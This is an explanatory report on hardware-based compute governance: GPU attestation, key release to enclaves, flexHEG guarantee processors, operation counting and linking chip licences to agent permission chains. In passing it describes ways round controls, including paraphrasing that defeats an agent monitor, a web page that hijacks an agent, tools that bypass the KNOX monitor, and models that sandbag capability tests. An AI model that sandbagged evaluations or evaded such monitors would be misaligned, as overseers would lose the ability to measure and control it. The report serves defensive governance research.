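Nvidia (2026) announced in May that Vera Rubin would treat a whole rack as one enclave, and named eleven cloud providers that were adopting its confidential computing. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud made the racks generally available on 1 December 2026. Rack-wide protection seems to be taking longer to reach customers. Microsoft had the racks running in November, but *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026)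 describes Nvidia and Microsoft as still working to extend confidential computing to rack scale. Google is also bringing confidential computing to its own accelerators, called TPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential TPU system pairs them with AMD CPUs.

To attest a rack, the verifier needs a report from each of its 72 GPUs, plus evidence that those GPUs are connected to each other and that none of the reports came from a genuine GPU outside the rack. Birkholz and colleagues describe a design in which one component gathers the others' evidence and adds its own evidence about how the whole device is laid out. In a June conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed several open problems, including securely binding separate parts, inconsistent implementations, and gaps in the standards for attestation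 policy. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 of these racks, so the licensing body would also need evidence about the connections between racks.

Attestation can reveal changes to the software it measures, but Nvidia overstates this in its announcement by claiming that attestation ensures the rack is "tamper-proof". Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper explicitly excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what Nvidia's protection covers, and an owner who extracted an attestation key could forge reports.

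### What a report leaves out

Suppose all the chips in the licence pass. The licensing body would know a good deal about the machines, but less about the work.

| Question | Can attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip, and which one? | Yes, from the certificates and the device identifier |
| Which firmware and settings does it have? | Yes |
| Which program did the machine load? | Yes, if the CPU side measured it and someone knows the expected hash |
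| Which model is it running? | Only if approved software also measures the weights |
| What data or instructions did the program receive? | Only if approved software records them |
| Who asked for the work, and why? | No |
| Will the output cause harm? | No |

The last two are the hardest to fix. A program that predicts how molecules affect the human body can help a chemist avoid poisonous drugs or find new poisons. The code, weights and chip are the same in both cases, so all the hashes match. An approved training program could likewise learn from a harmless dataset one day and a dangerous one the next.

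The machine could also hash the dataset, but a hash is useful only to someone who already knows what data it stands for. Hashing could therefore work for a fixed dataset that a regulator has examined in advance, but not for a chatbot, whose users write something new each time.

A more promising option is to have the approved program inspect each request and refuse the dangerous ones. Attestation could then show that the machine had loaded the program with its filter intact, but not that the filter reliably identifies dangerous requests. For example, careful paraphrasing usually defeated SentinelAgent's check on the purpose of subtasks, and would have done so just as easily if the check had run inside an enclave.

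Policy writers who favour hardware controls accept this limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) matches five threats from openly available AI models to controls in hardware, software, institutions and liability law. The only hardware control it lists against large-scale misuse, such as weapons development or cyberattacks, is a cap on compute for workloads that have not passed attestation. It classes output filters and use restrictions as software controls. The paper makes a policy argument and does not test any system, but this division fits how attestation works.

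Attestation also covers only the chips that submit reports. If the operator secretly runs 11,000 chips, it can provide perfect reports for 10,000 and leave out the rest. The unique device identifiers let the licensing body check that it has not counted a chip twice, but it would need sales records, inspections or another independent count to find the missing 1,000. Proving a chip's location also requires a separate check.

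A genuine chip is also not necessarily an authorised one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, the licensing body would need a list of the specific chips its licence covers.

Confidential computing can make some oversight harder, because Nvidia designed it to protect customers from the operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, since these might reveal what a customer is doing, and limits remote management tools to basic information about the card's health. A cloud provider can still record chip-hours and power draw, but loses some detail that could help it recognise a forbidden training run. The approved software inside the enclave would have to supply that information instead.

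### Making a key depend on the report

A machine that fails attestation keeps working unless someone withholds something it needs. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sells devices containing an encrypted AI model. The manufacturer's server sends the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation, so even a device's owner may be unable to copy the model.

Nvidia's confidential computing supports attestation for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how a model's owner can send decryption keys to the virtual machine after the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements are checked together. Spectro Cloud markets a product in which another company, Fortanix, attests AI workloads and releases keys to them.

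A laboratory may want to run its model on an operator's GPUs without letting the operator copy the weights. The laboratory encrypts the weights with a key *K*, gives the operator the encrypted file, and keeps *K* on its own key server. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine with software the laboratory has approved. That software generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in the virtual machine's encrypted memory.

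The laboratory's key server now sends a nonce. The CPU signs a report containing the nonce, the virtual machine's measurements and a hash of its new public key, while the GPU produces its own report. If the verifier accepts both reports and the software is on the laboratory's list, the key server encrypts *K* with the virtual machine's public key and sends the result to the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts *K*, uses it to decrypt the weights, and passes the weights to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

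If the operator changes the software to save a copy of the weights, the measurements no longer match and the laboratory withholds *K*. If it sends a report saved from last week, the nonce is wrong. If it forwards a genuine report from one machine to get *K* for another, the second machine can't open the reply, because only the machine that produced the report has the private key.

Confidential computing slows the chips only slightly. In Nvidia's tests of a large language model on its B300 GPUs, turning it on lowered the rate of output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. The tests covered running a finished model, not training one.

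Releasing a key this way controls access to the weights but not to the GPU. An operator that fails the check can turn off confidential mode and run any model whose weights it already has. A laboratory that trains its own model on its own chips doesn't need anyone else's key. The method therefore works well for a model's owner but much less well for a licensing body, unless the chips need something that only the licensing body can provide.

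Another weakness is that attestation typically happens once, when the workload starts, according to Nvidia. If the laboratory changes its mind an hour later, the virtual machine still has *K*. The laboratory can reduce this risk by making the software pass attestation every few minutes to get a new short-lived credential, but this works only if the approved software stops when the credential expires. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, in which a timer in protected hardware restarts the machine unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results. The timer is meant to defeat malware that blocks updates, but a similar one could interrupt a machine whose software no longer passes attestation.

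### Proving which agent is asking

The sub-agent at the end of the permission chain can prove its identity by signing its request with a private key. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends SPIFFE, a standard that gives cryptographic identities to running programs. The paper notes that non-human identities, such as agents and automated accounts, outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1, and that agents often pass credentials along chains that nobody verifies cryptographically.

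A signature shows only that something had access to the key. The agent's signature would still be valid if the team had replaced its model with a cheaper one, removed a safety filter or given it new tools. A scheduler that trusts "agent 7" because somebody tested it last month can't detect from the signature that the agent has changed since then.

Attestation could narrow this gap if a key server released the agent's signing key only to an enclave running the approved code and model. The approved code would have to hash the weights before using them and record the hash somewhere the CPU's attestation report covers, such as TDX's runtime registers. A valid signature would then be evidence that an enclave running the approved code and model had received the key. A thousand copies of the agent would have the same measurements, so each would still need its own key for the scheduler to tell them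 apart and count each one's usage against the right budget.

Many agents send their text to a model on another company's servers. An enclave around the agent's code would prove nothing about that model, so the company running the model would have to provide its own attestation.

Even complete attestation of the code and weights would leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. An agent acts on instructions, web pages and documents that arrive after it starts, and Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that some agents also keep memories between sessions. Two agents with identical measurements could therefore use 100 chip-hours very differently. If a malicious web page persuades one of them to start a job for a stranger, its attestation report will still be correct, and the scheduler will have to rely on the limits in the agent's capability token to contain the damage.

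## Can a chip check what it is being used for?

An attestation report can identify the program a machine has loaded. A compute licence, a signed permit that the chip itself checks, can stop the chip from working after the permit expires. Neither checks what the program is being used for, so an operator with a valid licence and approved training software could still train a much larger model than the licensing body intended.

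Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposal to close this gap by adding a second, smaller processor that checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules. The concept came from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. ARIA, a British agency that funds speculative research, commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025.

### A second processor beside the chip

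*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both the processor and the AI chip, and should wipe their secret keys if anyone tries to open it.

The owner could use the guarantee processor only to produce evidence. The processor would sign "receipts" describing what the chip had done, and the owner would decide whether to show them to anyone. Alternatively, the processor's firmware could contain rules and block any work that broke them. A binding commitment is an option between these two, in which the owner locks its own chips to a rule for, say, six months and cannot undo the lock, which others can verify. Two rival laboratories could make matching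 promises this way without submitting to a regulator.

A separate guarantee processor is useful because an AI accelerator is too complex, and its design too secret, for outsiders to audit. The guarantee processor can be simple and open-source, which brings it closer to Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the check completely. But it needs accurate information. If it relied on the accelerator's counters, someone who had altered the accelerator could feed it false numbers.

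The *interlock* is meant to solve this problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data can enter or leave the accelerator. An earlier sketch, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), also had instructions pass through the extra processor. The interlock does not need to see inside the accelerator, because results are useless until they leave it, and they can leave only through the interlock. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data and gives the key only to approved chips. If a licence covers 10,000 chips, an extra chip would be unable to decrypt the data it received.

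The closer the interlock is to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes over the link that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own, respectively. They favour using the network interface controller, which connects a machine to the rest of the data centre, partly because other companies can make replacements. However, GPUs in the same rack exchange much of their data over faster links that bypass this controller. To follow that work, the controller would have to read the GPUs' memory, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify what it reads.

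### Four ways to check a workload

In theory, a developer could prove facts about a workload with mathematics alone. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the data. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a think-tank paper, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, which involves far more data than the blockchain systems that have driven the methods' development. Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to use trusted hardware instead.

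The simplest method is to keep logs for a later audit. At random moments, the guarantee processor stores a hash of the accelerator's memory. The developer later gives auditors full copies of the memory that match those hashes, along with the code and data that explain how one copy led to the next. This needs little new technology, but it exposes the developer's secrets and takes a lot of skilled engineers' time. The developer could instead keep the logs private unless there was an incident, as airlines do with flight recorders.

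Local scanning keeps the secrets on the machine. The guarantee processor estimates what kind of job is running from power use, memory patterns and network traffic. Developers don't have to change their code, but some estimates will be wrong, and a developer who doesn't fear detection can keep altering a forbidden job until it passes. Hiding how the scanner works would make this harder, but countries that rely on a shared design will probably want to read all of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest saving the logs and scanning them again when the software has improved, so a developer whose forbidden job passes the first scan would still risk being caught later.

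In a third approach, the developer declares a *compute graph*, which lists every operation and data transfer in order. The guarantee processor checks the list against the rules and redoes randomly chosen operations to test whether the list is true. Ideally, it would be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it could recheck about one operation in 192. If a developer falsified 1,000 operations without being able to predict the checks, the chance that none would be rechecked is (1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the processor reads the real data.

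For some jobs, the developer can declare the whole graph in advance, but when the route through the model depends on the data, the developer has to declare each operation as it happens. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips working on one job would add a gigabyte to the lists every second. No single guarantee processor could store all of this for long, so each would have to summarise its own part.

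A chip could also accept work only through an approved software framework. If the framework makes developers declare a model's size before it allocates any chips, a size limit is easy to check. If it has no function for a forbidden operation, developers can't request that operation. However, developers have to rewrite their code to fit the framework.

For long-term research, Petrie and Aarne prefer the compute graph, with each operation declared as it runs. It would be more private than audits, harder to fool than scanning, and less restrictive than a framework, but it needs the most research. They estimate that the language for describing workloads and the system for checking them would take about 20 person-years.

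### Counting operations across many chips

Laws on AI often refer to the number of operations used to train a model. Limiting the chip-hours in each licence does not cap this number, because an operator can keep training the same model under new licences. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so 10,000 of them could do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ during a seven-day licence. With a new licence every week, the operator could pass 10²⁶ in the ninth week without breaking the terms of any licence.

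Catching this requires sending the count along with the data. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each interlock keeps a log with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Whenever it sends data, it attaches the whole log. The receiving interlock copies any entries it lacks, and if both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the larger number.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its own result back.

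| Step | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| B receives A's result and does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. If each chip had kept only one running total, B would have labelled its result "3,000", and A would have added that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. The separate entries prevent this double counting because A's 2,000 operations appear under the same name in both logs. If A then does 500 more, its entry rises to 2,500 and the total to 3,500. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes.

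A developer could try to get around a limit on operations per run by saving a partly trained model and loading it into a new run as "training data", which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor inspect imported data and sign its hash, or accepting only data whose hash was recorded months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer could still reach 10²⁷ by chaining runs, but it would take about 30 months.

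The method also assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own chip. The count could come from the accelerator's performance counters or from the programs sent to it, but both require some trust in the accelerator, which the interlock was supposed to make unnecessary. A cautious rule could assume that every chip ran at top speed whenever it was switched on, which would require only a reliable clock but would overstate the total. The final model's log can also undercount. If some chips generate thousands of failed attempts at a problem and never send them on, the log omits their work.

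Guarantee processors can combine the counts into a short statement, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations", without revealing the details. An operator could also show that it had not done something by accounting for all its chips' time. If receipts for permitted jobs and idle time covered 1,600,000 of the licence's 1,680,000 chip-hours, at most 80,000 chip-hours could have gone into a forbidden run on those chips.

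### Changing the rules

AI methods change quickly, so permanent rules could soon be useless. The guarantee processor therefore keeps its rules in firmware and accepts new firmware only if enough named parties have signed it. Suppose five parties have signing keys and any three can approve a change. The processor checks each signature and accepts the update once it has valid ones from three different parties. The number of signatures required can depend on the change. Three might be enough to move a limit within a set range, while rewriting the rules might take all five.

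An owner who preferred the old rules could decline to install the new ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes that each version of the rules expire, perhaps after three months, and that any chip not updated by then lock. To keep a deadlock among the signers from shutting down every chip, a majority could extend the current version. But with five signers, for example, all five could sign a stricter version, and three could then secretly extend the old one for use in their own data centres. Attesting each chip's firmware version would help, but an owner could claim to have lost the chips that still ran the old rules.

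A rule can also restrict how it is later amended. This is fairly easy if the restriction is procedural, because the old firmware controls whether the new version is installed. If version 1 requires all five signatures to change the list of signers, three signers cannot install a version 2 that removes the other two.

Restrictions on an update's content are much harder to enforce. Suppose version 1 forbids any later version from making chips report their location to a government. Before installing version 2, the processor would have to work out from version 2's code whether it would do this, even indirectly. Petrie and colleagues conclude that enforcing such restrictions would require a precise language for writing rules and a bottom layer of firmware that no update could change. Any mistake in that layer would be permanent.

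The original concept relied on restrictions of this kind. In a talk, David "davidad" Dalrymple specified that owners must be able to trust the device not to spy on them, regardless of future updates. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think this requirement is probably infeasible in early versions.

Aarne and Petrie describe a simpler restriction, a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. Making updates voluntary would have much the same effect, since owners could install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But the rules would have to start strict, and nobody could force owners to install a security fix.

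### How long would it take?

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these checks to AI chips. The stronger options generally take longer.

| Route | Security | Speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it into new chips | Strongest, since an attacker would have to alter signals inside the chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | The chip maker has to redesign its products |
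| Add parts to existing machines | Weaker, since an attacker may be able to detach them | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward | Data-centre operators have to accept the new parts |
| Update the firmware | Limited by the chip's existing defences | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward | The component's maker has to sign the update, and outsiders may struggle to audit it |
| Run checking software in a secure enclave | Weakest | Fastest | The developer can run other software instead |

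The figure for new chips is the sum of two estimates. Petrie and Aarne guess that chip makers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, and that the previous generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The second estimate is based on research by Epoch AI. This second period is short because the total stock of computing power has been growing fast. If it doubles every ten months, as Epoch AI estimated for Nvidia chips, it grows about ninefold in 2.7 years, and the old chips become a small share of the total. If growth slows, they stay important for longer.

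Even then, most of the old chips would still work. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records, inspections to stop anyone from gathering unmodified chips into large clusters, and a recall to retrofit some of the chips. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, which would be hard to track and awkward to use in large numbers. These measures could make a secret frontier-scale project difficult, but small groups would still have some unrestricted compute.

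Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. That now looks very unlikely for the full design. If a chip maker had started work when the reports appeared, then by their estimate the new chips would displace older ones between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

Developers have built some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, reports tests of a way to disable a GPU permanently, though not yet in combination with tamper sensors. In April 2026, Ansari found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and listed basic unanswered questions, such as what should happen when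 one party doesn't reply.

Funding has also been modest. Petrie and Aarne thought a working version would cost an outside group $10 million to $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in grants to companies such as Amodo Design and TamperSec and to several universities. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million for a wider set of hardware checks. Together these barely reach the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range, though governments and chip makers may be spending more privately.

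The software route has moved faster. Nvidia, for example, has extended confidential computing beyond single GPUs. AI coding tools may shorten the work on checking software, as Petrie and colleagues hoped, but they do less to speed up making and installing chips.

### Rules about danger and purpose

A chip can count operations, linked chips or bytes of data, but it can't measure danger or purpose. A rule about danger or purpose therefore needs a measurable stand-in, and a developer may be able to satisfy the stand-in without meeting the rule's aim.

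| Aim | Measurable stand-in | How a developer could comply and still miss the aim |
|---|---|---|
| No models with dangerous abilities | Operations used in training | Find a more efficient training method, or split the system into smaller models |
| No models with dangerous abilities | Scores on an automated test | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Proper supervision of AI agents | Computing power spent on supervision | Run a supervisor that approves almost everything |
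| No AI training on dangerous biological data | A detector for known types of data | Disguise the data |

The operation count is the easiest of these to enforce, but it becomes a worse indicator of danger as training methods improve. Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help the developers with the most compute, who can use their more capable models to build defences. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to govern whichever models are most advanced at the time, but it is less reassuring if a certain ability would be dangerous in anyone's hands, because a fixed limit will eventually permit models that have it.

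Developers can also exploit the way the limit defines a model. In a *mixture of experts*, a system sends each request to one or more of several specialised networks. If a developer trains these networks separately, each can stay under the limit, and the guarantee processors may not detect that they belong together. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller networks to make the system less capable, which would reduce the benefit. Developers might also move finished models to unrestricted chips, then combine them or train them further. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would help more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, so they suggest setting limits cautiously enough to allow for it.

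Testing a model's abilities comes closer to measuring danger, but the result is harder to trust because a developer can train a model to hide what it can do. FlexHEG could help by running the test while keeping the questions secret from the developer and the model's weights secret from the tester. Researchers have built a prototype of this with existing enclaves. Keeping the questions secret would make it harder to train a model for them, but the model might still recognise that it was being tested and deliberately do badly.

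The supervision rule has more merit than the table suggests. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring developers to spend a minimum amount of compute on supervising each model in use, while letting them choose the method. Developers would have to pay for the compute anyway, so they would save nothing by choosing a useless supervisor. They would still be tempted to choose a lenient one, because a strict supervisor interrupts the agents and slows their work.

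Purpose is even harder to check, because harmless and harmful uses may not differ in anything the chip can measure. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws, which the user may want to repair or exploit. The program that can help a chemist avoid poisons or find new ones presents the same problem.

One way round this is to allow only approved work. Chips in a data centre that serves customers could be set to run only certain models with their safeguards in place, so the guarantee processor would need to identify the model but not the user's intentions. This suits a company that runs the same few models much better than a laboratory that tries new ones. Like a filter inside an enclave, it also relies on the safeguards to recognise misuse.

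Alternatively, a trusted outside party could supply the missing context, for example by certifying that a user is testing its own systems. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would give the outside party a great deal of power, since it could block even harmless work by withholding the certificate.

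## How could a chip licence and a software permission chain be joined?

A permission chain records which agent asked for a job and whose budget it will use, but a dishonest operator can ignore it. In the usual proposal for a compute licence, each chip stores the licensing body's public key, checks the signature on a licence that sets a budget and an expiry date, and stops when the budget is used up or the licence expires. A dishonest operator would find this much harder to bypass, but the licence doesn't record teams, agents or tasks.

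Designers could connect a chip licence to a software permission chain by making the licence the first grant in the chain, by giving keys only to machines that pass attestation, or by running the token-checking program inside an enclave. These methods guard against different kinds of cheating, and a designer could use all three together.

### The licence as the first grant

The simplest way to join the two is to treat the licence as the top of the chain. The licensing body signs 10,000 licences, each of which names one chip and allows it 168 hours of work before the end of day 7. Together the licences add up to the operator's 1,680,000 chip-hours. No chip needs to track the total, because each counts its own hours and the licensing body has signed only 10,000 licences.

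The operator then divides the hours with ordinary tokens. It could still promise 1,000,000 chip-hours to each of two laboratories, but its chips would stop before delivering both. The cap holds even if the operator's scheduler can't be trusted or the network is down. The licensing body has to trust its own signing key, its list of chips, and the counter and clock in each chip.

Everyone below the operator gains much less. If the operator gave one laboratory's hours to another, every chip would stay within its licence, so none would detect the switch. The laboratory could ask for its own chips, with licences in its name. Its 400,000 chip-hours would require about 2,380 chips for the whole week, and they would sit idle whenever the laboratory had no work for them. The sub-agent's 100 chip-hours might be a ten-hour job on ten chips, and someone would have to sign a new licence for each chip.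 Hardware limits therefore suit the large grants near the top of the chain, which change slowly, while a scheduler can share out the smaller ones more efficiently.

### One request under five grants

Suppose it is noon on day 2, and all 10,000 chips have been busy for the 36 hours since the licence began. The sub-agent asks for 10 chips for 6 hours, or 60 chip-hours. The grants are from the earlier example, with invented figures for the work each covers and the hours already used or reserved.

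| Grant held by | Permitted work | Granted | Used or reserved | Left | Expires at end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Any work on the listed chips | 1,680,000 | 360,000 | 1,320,000 | Day 7 |
| Laboratory | Work on its registered models | 400,000 | 130,000 | 270,000 | Day 7 |
| Team | Training and testing model M | 50,000 | 21,000 | 29,000 | Day 5 |
| Agent | Testing model M | 2,000 | 1,960 | 40 | Day 3 |
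| Sub-agent | Testing model M on dataset 12 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Day 2 |

The sub-agent's effective authority is whatever all five grants allow at once. If grant *i* permits the set of actions *Aᵢ*, expires at *eᵢ* and has a budget *bᵢ*, of which everyone beneath it has together used or reserved *uᵢ*, then:

- the permitted actions are the intersection *A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A₅*
- the expiry is the earliest of the *eᵢ*
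- the hours available are the smallest of the *bᵢ − uᵢ*

The sub-agent's own token allows 100 chip-hours, but the agent above it has only 40 left because its other sub-agents have used the rest. The scheduler must refuse the six-hour job, though it could accept a four-hour job on the same 10 chips. It must also refuse a 20-hour job on one chip. That job would use only 20 chip-hours, but the sub-agent's permission ends in 12 hours.

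The last token is the narrowest, but it is enough on its own only if nothing changes after a grant. Other agents spend from shared budgets, and people change their minds. If the team found a fault in model M at one o'clock and withdrew permission to use it, the intersection would be empty, even though the sub-agent's token would be unchanged.

A chip licence can enforce only the top row of the table. The operator's software has to enforce the other four, so the licensing body and the laboratory both have an interest in what that software is.

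### Keys that only attested machines receive

A licensing body could renew chip licences only for machines whose attestation reports show the approved scheduler. Licensed chips cannot work without a valid licence, so if an operator altered its scheduler on day 3, its chips would stop when the licence expired on day 7. This would work even if the operator had its own models, whereas releasing a model's decryption key only to attested machines gives the body little control over such an operator.

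The same method can protect credentials further down the chain. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes writing the enclave's measurement into a short-lived OAuth token so that another process on the same machine cannot reuse a copy. The enclave would attest again every 60 seconds, and the agent would halt if a network failure lasted longer than that. Sharma's speed figures are design targets that have not yet been tested on real hardware.

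This approach makes stolen tokens less useful, and it lets the issuer cut off a machine by refusing to renew its key. It still relies on the verifier, the key server, the chip makers that vouch for the hardware, and the approved software once it has the key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for tying an agent's login key to hardware, notes that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program asked for a signature. Malware that cannot copy the key may therefore still be able to use it. The design uses software to check which program is asking, but someone with administrator rights can defeat that check. Nobody has yet built the full design.

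### A token checker inside an enclave

Moving a token checker such as AgentCap's into an enclave would let the laboratory or the licensing body verify which checker is running, and would stop the operator from editing it unnoticed.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an Nvidia H100. It is meant to let regulators test AI agents without seeing the model's weights. Before the agent reads any outside text, a planning model turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected tool calls, with limits on what each tool may do. A monitor in the enclave compares every action with this list and blocks anything that differs. It also records each action and decision in a chain of hashes, and one signed hardware report covers the whole record.

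In tests with three agent models, the monitor blocked every attempted departure from the list without blocking any permitted calls. It did less well on privacy law, where it used a language model to judge whether the agent's disclosures complied. There it blocked between 82% and 100% of violations, depending on the agent model. SentinelAgent's checks were also reliable for exact limits and weaker for meaning.

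KNOX also shows how hard it is to route every action through the monitor, because a compromised tool can bypass it by making requests directly to the operating system. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden requests, and adding operating-system filters stopped them all. But the hardware report does not directly prove that those filters are in place, and Duddu and colleagues leave that proof to future work.

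For compute, this weakness could be serious. An operator could leave the attested scheduler running for inspectors to see and start other jobs by logging in to the machines. To prevent that, the chip itself would have to refuse any job that the scheduler had not approved. A design that combined all three methods might work like this:

1. The scheduler starts in an enclave and generates a key pair. Its attestation report includes a hash of the public key.
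2. The licensing body checks the report, then signs chip licences that name this public key as well as a budget and an expiry date.
3. The sub-agent presents its chain of tokens. The scheduler checks them and reserves the hours at every level.
4. The scheduler signs a job ticket that states the chips, the program's hash and a time limit.
5. Each chip checks that its licence names the key that signed the ticket. It runs the job and stops at the time limit.

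An engineer who logged in directly would have no ticket, so the chips would not run the work. The drawback is that the chip would be more complicated, because it would have to check tickets and programs as well as count hours. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be a natural place for these checks.

The scheduler also needs a reliable record of how much of each budget has been used. The operator controls the disks, so it could shut down the enclave and restore Monday's copy of the accounts, when the budgets were still full. It could also run two copies of the scheduler, each with the whole budget to allocate. A counter in protected hardware that can only move forward would help against restoring old accounts, and the licence could name a single scheduler to prevent duplicates. If both defences failed, the chips' own counters would still stop the operator at 1,680,000 chip-hours, although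 someone else might have used the laboratory's share.

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes a related arrangement in which a protected component approves one specific action, such as a payment or the release of a GPU's output, and an independent check verifies the approval again where the action takes effect. The document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF. It is due to expire in March 2027 and is not a standard. Its sample code passed all 58 of its tests, but these ran as ordinary Python software with test keys and did not use protected hardware.

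### What the prototypes cost

Researchers have built several systems that tie agents to attested hardware, but none of those described here includes a chip licence. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which combines measurements of the agent, its model and the machine into one attested identity. Omega keeps its policy checks outside the agent's reach, and its rules can limit how many times an agent calls a tool. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove that a chatbot's reply went through a stated safety filter. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports how long it takes to attest a virtual machine and GPU together. *AIP* (2026), by contrast, covers delegation tokens in software alone.

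| System | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Omega, by Bodea and colleagues | AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 | 8.3 s to attest the machine, 15.6 s the model, 1.6 s the agent, and about 0.2 s for input and output |
| KNOX, by Duddu and colleagues | Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 | About 4 ms for a hardware report and 0.1 ms for a signature made inside the enclave |
| *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* | Secure enclave | 25% to 38% longer to filter and generate a reply, plus about 100 ms for attestation |
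| *EnclaveX* | Intel TDX and Nvidia H200 | 1.16 s for its baseline, standard attestation of both |
| *AIP* | None required | 2.35 ms in a delegation that took 2,749 ms |

The figures for attestation range from milliseconds to many seconds partly because they measure different things. The KNOX figure covers only producing the evidence and excludes the one-time hashing of the model's weights. The EnclaveX test includes the exchange with a verifier on the same machine, while Omega's verifier was a separate service reached over HTTPS.

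Omega's four steps take about 26 seconds in total, which is negligible for a training job that runs for days but not for a sub-agent that exists for ten seconds. Omega can save time by reusing earlier attestation results, and runs many agents in one virtual machine instead of starting a new one for each. Even so, each turn of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs.

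The sensible arrangement is therefore to attest a machine occasionally and check tokens at every request. KNOX similarly uses the hardware to attest once to a signing key inside the enclave. That key then signs each record in a fortieth of the time a new hardware report would take.

These prototypes are incomplete. The Omega tests ran without the hardware barriers meant to separate agents from the policy checker, although Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add very little delay. Both Omega and KNOX exclude physical attacks. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) shows how to bind a record of an agent's actions to the state of its machine, but it uses a software imitation of a trusted platform module, so it provides no hardware protection.

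### Fifteen minutes or seven days

Revocation can take much longer with a chip licence than with a software permission. An agent with a 15-minute token can be cut off within 15 minutes, while chips with a seven-day licence may run for another week. Sharma expresses the exposure as the rate of activity multiplied by the delay. For compute, the rate is the number of chips.

| Time until permission lapses | Used by 50 chips | Used by 10,000 chips |
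|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8 chip-hours | 167 chip-hours |
| 15 minutes | 12.5 chip-hours | 2,500 chip-hours |
| 1 day | 1,200 chip-hours | 240,000 chip-hours |
| 7 days | 8,400 chip-hours | 1,680,000 chip-hours |

These are worst cases, in which someone withdraws permission just after renewing it. If they withdraw it at a random moment, the average delay is half as long.

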